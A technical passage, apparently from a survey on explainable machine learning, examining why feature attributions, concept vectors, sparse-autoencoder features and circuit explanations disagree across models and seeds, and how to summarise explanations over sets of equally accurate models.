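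This is probably a case where explanations disagree although the models follow the same rule. Removing words could not reveal the rule, so the analyst would instead add "John" to a sentence that lacks it and check that every model changes its prediction. The analyst would then replace each of the other words in turn and check that the outputs barely change. If replacing one of those words did noticeably change one model's output, that model's attribution would reflect a real difference between it and the others. Absence is less of a problem in tables, because a column can record that something is missing and SHAP can give credit to that column.

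Loncour and colleagues found a similar pattern in real texts. Stability differed between the news and opinion classes, and was lower for both than in a task that separated astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts. They suggest this is because the two fields have more distinctive vocabularies. The tasks also differed in language, text length and underlying model, so this comparison cannot confirm that vocabulary is the reason.

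### Model family and a control that could not fail

In March 2026, Thackshanaramana argued that explanations disagree mainly because models belong to different families. He trained four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, with three seeds each. He then compared SHAP rankings on the test cases where all five models predicted the same class, which averaged 68% of the total.

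| Pairs | Comparisons | Mean Spearman correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and tree | 56,106 | 0.676 | 0.245 |
| Tree and linear | 37,404 | 0.415 | 0.318 |

The difference of 0.261 is 0.92 standard deviations (Cohen's d). A randomly chosen tree-tree pair agrees more closely than a randomly chosen tree-linear pair 75% of the time. The comparisons are far from independent because they come from only 360 models, but the difference was significant in 23 of the 24 datasets, which is hard to attribute to chance.

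Thackshanaramana tested whether training randomness caused the disagreement, using 20 datasets with fixed training and test sets. He compared XGBoost with logistic regression, and XGBoost with itself under a different seed. The correlation between the two model families averaged 0.369, and 61.9% of pairs were below 0.5. The correlation between XGBoost runs was 1.000 ± 0.000. He concludes that training variance explains none of the disagreement, and calls this the paper's central empirical result.

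The perfect correlation may also be due to the settings. According to the paper, all models used default hyperparameters. By default, XGBoost uses every row and column for every tree, so the random seed has no effect. Regularised logistic regression also gives the same weights under every seed. Unless the control departed from these defaults, it compared each model with an exact copy of itself, and because TreeSHAP is also deterministic, the correlation had to be 1. Caraker and colleagues prove that rankings reverse between equally good models, but they list a deterministic method that produces a single model as one of the few exceptions.

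The control therefore shows that the two families disagree when trained on the same data, but not that retraining has little effect. It also inflates the effect size. The reported Cohen's d of 2.78 uses the average of the two groups' variances, and one of those variances is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation of the cross-family pairs alone gives 1.97.

Retraining with a new seed is a useful control only if the seed changes the model. Random forests draw rows and columns at random by default, and XGBoost does so if set to use, say, 80% of each. Before comparing explanations, the analyst should check that the reseeded models give different probabilities for at least some inputs, since identical probabilities throughout would mean the seed had no effect. Explanations of tree models can vary between runs, as they did for the boosted trees in the freight study described earlier.

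Thackshanaramana's own results for neural networks, where the seed does matter, also weaken the claim about families. In a separate comparison, the mean correlations were:

| | Linear | Tree | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.827 | 0.525 | 0.509 |
| Tree | | 0.717 | 0.509 |
| Neural | | | 0.552 |

Two neural networks agreed with each other only slightly more than either agreed with a tree or a linear model. The author acknowledges that this complicates his account, and attributes the result to the networks' sensitivity to their starting weights and training order.

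Two other differences between the families could account for part of the main result. Logistic regression had an average accuracy of 79.2%, against 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree models, so the tree-linear pairs were less closely matched in accuracy. He also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, which can fill in absent features differently. Sampling noise in KernelSHAP is too small to explain the result, with a variance of 0.007 compared with 0.145 between models. But when he used LIME for both families on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. He thinks LIME hides differences between families by fitting a linear model to each of them. Using two versions of SHAP may also have widened the original gap. Running KernelSHAP on all five models with one shared background would distinguish between these explanations.

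None of these comparisons measured how the models' predictions change when a feature changes, which would matter for a fairness audit in one of his examples. From census data for predicting income, he took 200 people for whom XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction. The two models' top three features differed for 99.5% of them. XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation according to SHAP, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor looking at these lists might suspect only the logistic regression of using sex.

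Changing only the recorded sex would show whether each model uses that column. The relationship column also reveals a person's sex through the categories "husband" and "wife", so this change produces female husbands. The auditor should therefore run a second test that changes both columns together, turning each husband into a wife. If XGBoost's prediction changes only in the second test, the model treats men and women differently through the relationship column, which the auditor might have overlooked.

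## Comparing models by concepts and internal features

An attribution to debt refers to the same column of data in every model. But someone comparing two image classifiers may want to know whether both rely on stripes to recognise zebras, and no single pixel corresponds to stripes. The explanation then uses a *concept*, which is either a property that people can name or a direction in a model's internal activations. A layer's activations are the numbers its units output for one input. For a layer with 768 units, each input therefore corresponds to a point in 768-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed combination of units.

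Directions in one model's hidden layer can't be compared directly with directions in another's. If someone shuffles the units of a hidden layer and rewires their connections to match, the network gives the same outputs, but unit 17 now does what unit 402 did. Two networks can also have layers of different widths, which leaves the angle between their directions undefined. The analyst first has to work out which directions correspond, and mistakes at this step look like disagreement between the models. A shared set of examples provides the correspondence for a named concept, but the analyst has to match features that an algorithm discovers.

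### Fitting and scoring a named concept

The standard method for named concepts is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It works on one layer of a trained network:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as 30 pictures of striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the layer's activations.
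3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The *concept vector* v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept examples.
4. For each picture x of the class in question, compute the sensitivity S(x) = g(x) · v, where g(x) is the gradient of the class's output with respect to the layer's activations.
5. Report the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive.

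With two units, a gradient of (0.3, −0.1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) give a sensitivity of 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10, so moving the activations towards "striped" raises the zebra output for that picture. A score of 0.9 means that the sensitivity is positive for 90% of zebra pictures. The score uses only signs, so it does not measure how much stripes matter. Using only signs helps when comparing models, because a network with larger outputs does not automatically get a higher score.

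Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues refit the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new set of random pictures. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent effect.

This test is too lenient if the concept pictures stay the same in every refit. Suppose an analyst picks 30 pictures at random, calls them a concept, and computes each vector as their mean activation minus the mean of 30 new random pictures. If the network is linear above the layer, every picture has the same gradient, so each refit scores exactly 0 or 1. Because all 500 refits share the same 30 "concept" pictures, they tend to get the same score. With normally distributed activations, their average score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and this meaningless concept is significant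 under the t-test about 90% of the time.

A better test is to repeat the whole procedure with, say, 200 random "concepts" and see where the real concept's average falls among theirs. In the linear example, 20% of random concepts would average at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, so even an average of 0.9 for stripes would be weak evidence.

### Separating refitting noise from differences between models

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an analyst might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another on the same network. They prove that the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirm this on image, tabular, text and multimodal data. However, the TCAV score can stay noisy no matter how large N is.

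The reason is that step 5 uses only the sign of the estimated sensitivity. Suppose the true sensitivity is 0.02 and the estimate's standard error is 0.05 with 100 random examples. The estimate is then positive in 66% of refits. With 10,000 examples, the standard error falls to 0.005 and the estimate is almost always positive. If the true sensitivity is zero, the estimate is positive half the time however many examples are used. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the vote changes near zero. At α = 10, estimates within one standard error of zero give votes between 0.31 and 0.69 with 100 examples, and between 0.48 and 0.52 with 10,000.

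The smooth vote depends on the size of the gradients, so using the same α for two networks would give the one with larger outputs more extreme scores. Schnoor and colleagues derive a value of α that makes the vote equal the probability that the underlying sensitivity is positive, and an analyst can calculate this value separately for each network. The researchers also question the common practice of splitting the random examples among many vectors and averaging the scores, because one vector fitted to all the examples is less noisy.

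The analyst fits concept vectors for every model using the same concept pictures and random sets. Each model's vectors belong to a different space, so the analyst compares the models' scores instead. As with explainer seeds, the analyst then averages the squared score differences between refits that differ in both model and examples, and subtracts the average for refits on one model that differ only in examples.

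Each refit should resample the concept examples as well as the random ones, because the 1/N result covers only the random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which different example sets for the same concept gave vectors with low cosine similarity. A concept's direction also changes between layers, so when the layers of two architectures do not correspond, the analyst should report results for several layers of each.

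Testing each model's TCAV score against 0.5 does not test whether the models differ from each other. Stripes could be significant in one network and just short of significance in another even if the two networks' true scores were nearly equal. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two image networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, but the test they describe only compares each score with 0.5.

### Features that an autoencoder discovers

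Named concepts reveal only what someone thought to look for. *Sparse autoencoders* search for features without examples. An autoencoder is a small second network, trained on the activations h of one layer while the original network stays fixed:

z = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. One common method penalises the sum of z (the L1 penalty), and another, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries. Each column of W_dec is a direction that people treat as a feature, and the matching entry of z measures how active that feature is. The full set of directions, called the *dictionary*, is usually much larger than the number of units in the layer, in the hope that each direction will represent one thing.

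The autoencoder is the explainer here, and it has its own random initial weights, so comparing two dictionaries for the same network provides a noise floor. Researchers usually pair each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They then summarise the pairing in different ways. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average cosine to the nearest feature, the share of features whose nearest neighbour exceeds 0.7, and the share that also have the same partner whether matched by the columns of W_dec or the rows of W_enc. The same pair of dictionaries can look stable on the first measure and unstable on the last.

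That study also ignores the sign of the cosine. Since z is never negative, a feature and its opposite change the activations in opposite directions, so an analyst should keep the sign.

### How close a match luck can produce

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.036 for 768 dimensions. The largest of 16,000 such cosines is about four standard deviations above zero, or 0.14. For the largest of n cosines, the approximation √(2 ln n / d) gives 0.16 here, which is slightly too high. A cosine of 0.7 is far larger than chance would produce among random directions.

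Real activations, however, are not spread evenly over all dimensions. If nearly all their variation lay in 20 of the 768, the best match among 16,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.75 and pass the usual threshold. A mean activation far from zero has a similar effect, because every direction then leans towards that mean. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) grouped activations into clusters and compared the clusters' centres. The average cosine between centres was 0.36 for a language model, Pythia-160M, and 0.30 for a vision model, DINOv2. Subtracting the mean activation reduced both to almost exactly zero.

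An analyst should therefore subtract the mean, draw one random vector per feature from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, and match these random vectors. For a stricter reference, the analyst can train a second autoencoder on random data from that distribution, because training may itself pull features towards the directions of greatest variation.

Two runs can also appear to agree because they started from the same point. Brzozowski and Chung examined archetypal autoencoders, a variant designed to give more stable dictionaries. In the original comparison, both runs started from the same dictionary, so the distance between them was zero before training began. That comparison can't show whether independent runs converge. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different random starts, the average distance to the nearest feature was about 0.35 after 50 million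 tokens (pieces of text), compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK autoencoders. Plotting the distance throughout training would reveal a shared start, because the line would begin at zero.

### One model, many dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

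With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight others. Some features must therefore recur in almost every run and others in almost none. Many of the unshared features had explanations that predicted well when the features were active, so not all of them were meaningless.

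Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They report an average matched cosine of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on another layer of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features. Part of the contrast comes from the measure, because an average cosine of 0.80 is compatible with many pairs below 0.7. They also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency across the same three runs they report, which makes the figure somewhat flattering. Their breakdown by how often a feature is active is more informative:

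| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average matched cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A researcher studying a rare behaviour will probably depend on features from the upper rows. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, similarly reports that frequent features tend to be stable and that often fewer than half of all features persist across seeds.

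The studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those with the L1 penalty, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. One possible reason, which Brzozowski and Chung mention, is that the studies had different numbers of features that were never active. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found almost no unstable features with the L1 penalty, but those autoencoders explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for TopK. A fair comparison of stability would hold reconstruction quality fixed.

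Gerasimov and colleagues studied a single layer in the most detail. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 features, and counted a feature as recurring in another run if some feature there had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The stable group almost disappeared when they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the recurring features reflect something that GPT-2 learned. Automatically generated explanations could still score well on the random network, so recurrence needs to be checked even when a feature has a plausible explanation.

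The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features, but switching them off still affected GPT-2's next-token predictions much less than switching off the stable ones.

### The same subspace in different directions

A feature can fail to find a partner even though the other dictionary covers the same part of the activation space. Suppose one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains

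(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

Both dictionaries can express any point in the space. But each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other dictionary is 0.67, so no features match under the 0.7 rule.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that this explains much of the instability in GPT-2. The main directions among one run's unstable features also accurately captured other runs' unstable features. In a simulation, they generated data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same two-dimensional plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs.

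The GPT-2 evidence also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. A random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures, on average, r/d of the squared length of a random direction. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap a great deal. A comparison with random references drawn using the activations' covariance would show how much of the observed overlap is specific to the unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

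To do the same job, two sets of features that share a subspace must also be active on the same inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each setting, Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer, sampled 128 features from each and matched them to features in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs. Li then removed the contribution of each feature in a pair separately and ran the rest of the network. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes in the final output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the first feature.

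| Layer | Features | Active at once | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 79% | 70% |

In the two layer-11 settings, Li also matched features to autoencoders trained on random data with the same covariance as the activations. Only one pair out of 5,120 passed, so matches by chance were very rare. The differences between rows are harder to interpret because the settings vary in several ways at once. The layer 6 autoencoders were also not very sparse, with 552 features active at a time.

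The usual threshold of 0.7 is too low for predicting whether two features have the same effect. Let c be the cosine of the two directions, ρ the cosine of their activity across inputs, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. The squared difference between what the two features add to the layer, relative to the first feature, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

When two features have equal strength, the error is at most 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.875. Two features with c = 0.9 and ρ = 0.9 have an error of 0.38 and fail. The formula correctly predicted the result of the full behavioural test for about 99% of pairs, so an analyst can use it to screen matches at the layer itself and run the slower full test only on those that matter.

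Li also tried to reproduce each feature's effect with a weighted combination of all the features in the second dictionary. If unmatched features merely spanned the same subspace with different directions, this should have worked for many of them. It worked for at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of weakly matched pairs in each setting. The result is compatible with the findings on GPT-2, which concern only directions, whereas Li's test also requires the right activity on every input. But it means that a researcher who loses a feature after retraining the autoencoder usually cannot reproduce its effect by combining the new features.

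### Matching features across two models

For two separately trained models, the analyst has to match features by what they respond to, running both models on the same inputs and pairing the features whose activity correlates most. Li recounts that an early study did this with single units of two networks and found that some units clearly matched a single unit in the other network, while others matched only as groups.

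Rare features make these correlations unreliable. Suppose every feature is active on 5 of 10,000 images. If one feature is compared with 16,000 unrelated candidates, about 40 of them will share at least one active image with it by chance, which is enough for a correlation of about 0.2. The analyst should choose partners on one set of images, measure their correlation on another, and leave out features that are active on only a few images in either set.

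An unmatched feature may mean that the models differ, that the autoencoder found different features, or that the two dictionaries divide the same subspace differently. Comparisons within each model help to tell these apart:

1. Train several autoencoders on each model with independent starting weights, and match them by response within each model.
2. Match dictionaries across the models in the same way. If 45% of features are shared within a model and 40% across models, most of the missing 60% is not evidence that the models differ.
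3. Take the features that recur in nearly every dictionary of model A and look for them in several dictionaries of model B. If one is missing from all of them, the choice of dictionary is an unlikely reason.
4. For each missing feature, try to predict its activity on new inputs from all of model B's features together. If this succeeds, model B contains the same information in different directions.

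Li describes how Thasarathan and colleagues avoided matching features between models by training one autoencoder jointly on several vision models, so that each feature has the same activity value for all of them. This training aligns the concepts by construction, so they are easy to compare, but it cannot show that separate autoencoders would have found the same ones. Two models may also represent the same concept when only one of them uses it. An analyst could check for this by removing a shared feature from each model in turn and comparing the effects on the outputs.

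### Circuits and stable scores

A *circuit* explanation identifies the internal components, such as attention heads or neurons, that together produce a behaviour. Song and colleagues cite findings that several incompatible circuit explanations can fit the same behaviour of one model. They respond that circuits built from features that change between runs are suspect, and that more consistent features would make such explanations more reliable.

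Consistent features would not guarantee a unique circuit, though. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two components, a and b, which always compute the same value. Keeping either one alone preserves the behaviour, so there are two smallest circuits, and they share no components.

A search for circuits could pick a under one seed and b under another. Both would get a perfect score, so the standard deviation across seeds would be zero. A stable score therefore does not show that the search selected the same components. Autoencoders can also have similar reconstruction quality but learn different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data for autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction with 5 million tokens was only modestly worse than with 500 million, but just 2% of features strictly matched those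 from the 500-million-token run. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

Circuit scores can also hide other differences. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the activity of the others with their values on a contrasting input, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. The benchmark scores this from 0 for none to 1 for all of it, though scores can exceed 1, and averages over circuits of different sizes. The paper's method averages 5.6, so its circuits often favor the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. A random ranking gets about 0.25, because the largest circuits include nearly every component. Methods also rank the same components differently, especially the feedforward blocks.

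Anyone who repeats a circuit search should report how many of the selected components recur and how many would be expected to recur by chance. When two runs select different components, the analyst can remove each set separately and then both together. If the behaviour disappears only when both sets are removed, they are substitutes, and the explanation should name both.

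## Summarising many explanations and deciding what they support

A lender can't send an applicant 100 explanations of one refusal, so someone has to reduce them to a few lines. Different summaries of the same explanations can support different conclusions.

Suppose 100 equally accurate models reject the same applicant. In half of them, the attributions are 0.40 for debt, 0 for income and 0.10 for length of credit history. In the other half, the values for debt and income are swapped. The average is (0.20, 0.20, 0.10), which suggests that debt and income matter equally and that each matters twice as much as credit history. No model has this explanation, because in each one the attribution for either debt or income is zero. Averaging can also hide a feature's influence. If the attribution for age is +0.30 in half the models and −0.30 in the other half, the average is zero although every model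 relies on age.

| Summary | Result for debt, income and credit history | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Average and standard deviation | 0.20 ± 0.20, 0.20 ± 0.20, 0.10 ± 0 | The models form two groups |
| Range | 0 to 0.40, 0 to 0.40, 0.10 | No model gives a high value to both debt and income |
| Statements on which all models agree | Credit history counts towards refusal | How many models reject the other statements |
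| Groups | 50 models use debt and 50 use income | How much models differ within a group |

None of these summaries directly shows that debt and income together contribute 0.40 in every model. An analyst who suspects that two features substitute for each other should add their attributions within each model and summarise the sums as well.

The average is the right summary in one case, when the deployed model averages the outputs of the individual models. With shared background data, the deployed model's SHAP attribution is then exactly the average of the individual models' SHAP attributions. So if the lender deploys the average of all 100 models, (0.20, 0.20, 0.10) correctly explains the deployed model.

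### Model class reliance

The best-known summary by range is *model class reliance*, the lowest and highest importance of a feature over the Rashomon set. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici measure a single model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

MR(f) = (error after shuffling the feature) / (ordinary error)

A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts just as well with the feature scrambled.

The earlier regression with two correlated features shows how wide the range can be. With a correlation of 0.95, true weights of (0.5, 0.5) and a tolerance of 0.01, a model's weights could range from (0.18, 0.82) to (0.82, 0.18). For a model with weights (0.5 + t, 0.5 − t), shuffling feature 1 across people raises the mean squared error from 1 + 0.1t² to 1.5 + 1.95t + 2t².

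| Weights | Ordinary error | Error after shuffling feature 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.18, 0.82) | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| (0.82, 0.18) | 1.01 | 2.32 | 2.29 |

Model class reliance for feature 1 therefore runs from about 1.07 to 2.29. Allowing weights that don't sum to 1 barely widens this range. Since the lower end is above 1, every model within the tolerance relies on feature 1 at least a little. This no longer holds if the tolerance is raised to about 0.024, because a model with weights (0, 0.975) then qualifies, and it doesn't use feature 1 at all.

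Feature 2 has the same range, but the two features can't both be at the top of it in the same model. Shuffling both columns together, so that each person receives both values from the same other person, gives a ratio between about 2.7 and 3.1 across the Rashomon set. For strongly correlated features, an analyst should report the range for the group alongside the individual ranges.

### Why noise widens a range

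A range depends on the highest and lowest estimates, which are extreme partly because of estimation error. Suppose 100 models all have a true ratio of 1.50, and shuffling estimates each model's ratio with a standard error of 0.05. On average, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 standard errors too high and the lowest about 2.5 too low. The analyst would report a range of about 1.37 to 1.63 for models that don't differ at all. With 1,000 models, the range would be about 1.34 to 1.66.

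Estimation error also widens the observed range when the models do differ. If the true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.03 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.04, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05. For 100 models, the range of the estimates is then about 0.25, compared with 0.15 for the true ratios.

The analyst can remove most of this error by remeasuring the models with the highest and lowest estimates, using new cases and shuffles. The new range may be slightly too narrow, because another model may be the true extreme. A pool of trained models also tends to miss the extremes of the full Rashomon set. An observed range can therefore overstate the spread within the pool and still understate the spread across the full set.

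### Statements on which every model agrees

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose reporting only statements that hold in every good model. Their procedure for one prediction has three steps:

1. Check that every model places the prediction on the same side of the average prediction over the background data.
2. Keep only the features whose attribution has the same sign in every model.
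3. For each pair of remaining features, record that i matters more than j only if the attribution to i is at least as large in size as the attribution to j in every model.

The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unordered, in this case the pairs on which the models conflict. Averaging the attributions or ranks of models in the set orders those pairs too, but gives the same order as the partial order for every pair the partial order ranks.

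Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with five small networks trained on artificial data with four features. The outcome treats features 1 and 2 symmetrically, depends less on feature 3 and ignores feature 4. They explained a prediction for an input whose four values were equal, so features 1 and 2 should have received equal credit. The average attributions were 3.90 for feature 1, 4.65 for feature 2, 2.23 for feature 3 and −0.15 for feature 4. Averaging the ranks also put feature 2 first. But feature 1 ranked first in one network, which had the second-lowest test error. The partial order contains only two statements, that features 1 and 2 each matter more than feature 3. It omits feature 4 because the sign of its attribution differed between networks.

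Five networks can't show what every good model does. For linear models, though, a formula covers the whole Rashomon set. Any attribution, or any difference between two attributions, is a weighted sum of the model's weights, which we can write as a·w. Over all models with an average squared error within ε of the best, it runs between

a·w_best ± √( ε · aᵀA⁻¹a )

where A is the matrix of average products of the features. Take the regression above and a person two standard deviations above the mean on both features. At a tolerance of 0.01, the attribution to feature 1 runs from 0.36 to 1.64, so every good model agrees that it is positive. The difference between the two attributions runs from −1.26 to 1.26, so there is no agreement about which feature matters more.

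The formula also gives the tolerance at which each statement fails. For example, the interval for the attribution to feature 1 reaches zero when ε is about 0.024. Reporting this number is more informative than reporting a yes or no at one tolerance, because readers can compare it with the loss of accuracy they would accept.

For random forests, the method covers only part of the Rashomon set. Laberge and colleagues train 1,000 trees and consider every forest made from at least m of them. They choose m so that none of these forests can exceed the tolerance. A forest's SHAP attribution is the average over its trees, so the lowest value any of these forests could give is the average of the m lowest tree values. Forests with fewer trees may also be accurate enough, and some may contradict a statement on which the method reports agreement.

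### What unanimity can miss

When the analyst has only a sample of models, whether they all agree depends heavily on how many there are. If 10% of good models reject a statement, five randomly chosen ones will all accept it 59% of the time. If 100 randomly chosen models all accept a statement, the analyst can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of models from the same training procedure reject it.

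Noise has the opposite effect. Suppose 100 models all truly rank debt above income, but explainer noise gives each explanation an independent 1% chance of reversing that order. All 100 explanations will then agree only 37% of the time. The analyst should average over explainer seeds before looking for agreement, and report how many models disagree, because the partial order drops a statement whether 1 model in 100 disagrees or 50 do, and these cases support different conclusions.

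Laberge and colleagues suggest choosing the tolerance by plotting how many statements survive at each value and looking for a bend in the curve. This makes the statements less likely to be overturned by a slightly larger tolerance, but it also lets the explanations influence which models count as equally accurate. An analyst can avoid this by setting the tolerance beforehand and then showing what happens at larger values.

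Their house-price example shows another difficulty, which is that models with nearly equal error can predict very different prices for the same house. They accepted additive models with an error up to 200 dollars above the minimum, which is tiny for houses worth 50,000 to 500,000 dollars. Yet predictions for the cheapest house, which sold for 52,000 dollars, ran from 40,000 to 83,000. In all the models, overall quality and first-floor area were the most important reasons for its low price. The models differed on whether the lack of a garage lowered the prediction, although the best-fitting model clearly attributed a reduction to it. Some of this disagreement may arise because the models predict different prices. Restricting the set to models that also predict nearly the same price for this house would show how much disagreement remains.

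### Two defendants

One example in Laberge and colleagues' paper concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. A 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences scored 6 after a charge of petty theft. A 54-year-old white man with three priors scored 3 after an arrest for shoplifting. The researchers had no access to COMPAS, so they fitted their own models to its published scores, using seven features and kernel ridge regression, a flexible method for fitting curves. The best fit predicted 4.9 for the younger man and 2.5 for the older one. They then used Integrated Gradients, with the older man as the baseline, to divide this gap of 2.4 among the features.

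In the best-fitting model, age and race both raised the younger man's score relative to the older man's, while his lack of priors and lesser charge lowered it. Some of the models whose loss was at most 2% above the minimum gave race a negative attribution, so the models did not all agree that race raised the score. All the models still gave age a positive attribution, and age remained the most important feature.

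They compared only these two tolerances, but the formula also gives the interval's width for tolerances in between. The interval around the best fit widens with the square root of the tolerance, so quadrupling the tolerance doubles the width. The table uses invented attributions of 2.4 for age and 0.6 for race, with intervals that extend 0.8 each way at a tolerance of 2%.

| Tolerance | Attribution to age | Attribution to race | Agreement |
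|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | Both raise the score |
| 0.5% | 2.0 to 2.8 | 0.2 to 1.0 | Both raise the score |
| 2% | 1.6 to 3.2 | −0.2 to 1.4 | Only age raises the score |
| 8% | 0.8 to 4.0 | −1.0 to 2.2 | Only age raises the score |

With these numbers, agreement on race ends at a tolerance of about 1.1%, and agreement on age at 18%. Agreement on age holds up to a higher tolerance because age's attribution is larger relative to the width of its interval.

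At a tolerance of 2%, the set includes models in which race contributes substantially and models in which it contributes nothing, so the loss of agreement on race does not mean the models agree that it is irrelevant. These seven features and the published scores can't settle whether race explains the gap. The result shows even less about COMPAS itself, which uses 137 factors, and Laberge and colleagues warn against treating their analysis as fact about the system. Anyone whose risk score comes from one particular model still needs to know how that model uses race.

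### Groups of similar explanations

Grouping would have revealed the two halves of the pool at the start of this section. In *A 6 or a 9?*, Zuin and Veloso (2025) use groups to build a better predictor, the Rashomon Ensemble. They train many decision trees, each on a random subset of the features, and keep those that perform about as well as a reference model. They then compute a list of SHAP values describing how each tree uses the features, and use K-means clustering to group trees with similar lists. The method takes a representative from each group, adds features that improve the ensemble without moving the representative into another group, and combines the resulting models.

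Tests of the method used nine classification datasets, with 100,000 sampled trees for each. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset | Rashomon Ensemble | Best of eight other methods | Trees that qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck failures (APS) | 0.911 | 0.888 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | 0.839 | 0.834 | 50.3% |
| Wine quality | 0.805 | 0.804 | 8.9% |
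| Nursery applications | 0.999 | 0.999 | 83.2% |
| Breast cancer (WDBC) | 0.974 | 0.975 | 21.5% |
| Hospital readmission | 0.618 | 0.619 | 17.4% |
| Gamma rays (MAGIC) | 0.848 | 0.897 | 19.4% |
| Artificial data (MADELON) | 0.746 | 0.852 | Under 0.5% |
| Speed dating | 0.632 | 0.801 | Under 0.5% |

The ensemble came first on three datasets, tied on one, fell 0.001 short on two and lost clearly on the other three. Zuin and Veloso attribute two of these clear losses to the small number of qualifying trees. They mention improvements above 0.20 in their abstract, but the largest gain over the best competitor in this comparison is 0.023. These results suggest that choosing models with different explanations sometimes helps prediction, but they don't show that the groups correspond to different causes.

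The groups may partly be a product of the method. A tree trained without the debt column can't use debt in its predictions, so trees trained on different random columns will have different explanations even if trees trained on all the columns would agree. Zuin and Veloso also choose the number of groups by the *silhouette* score, which compares how close each model is to its own group and to the nearest other group. The score requires at least two groups, so this procedure can never result in just one. An analyst can run the same clustering on random data from a single normal distribution with the same average and covariance as the real explanations. If the silhouette is no higher for the real explanations, there is little evidence that they form separate groups.

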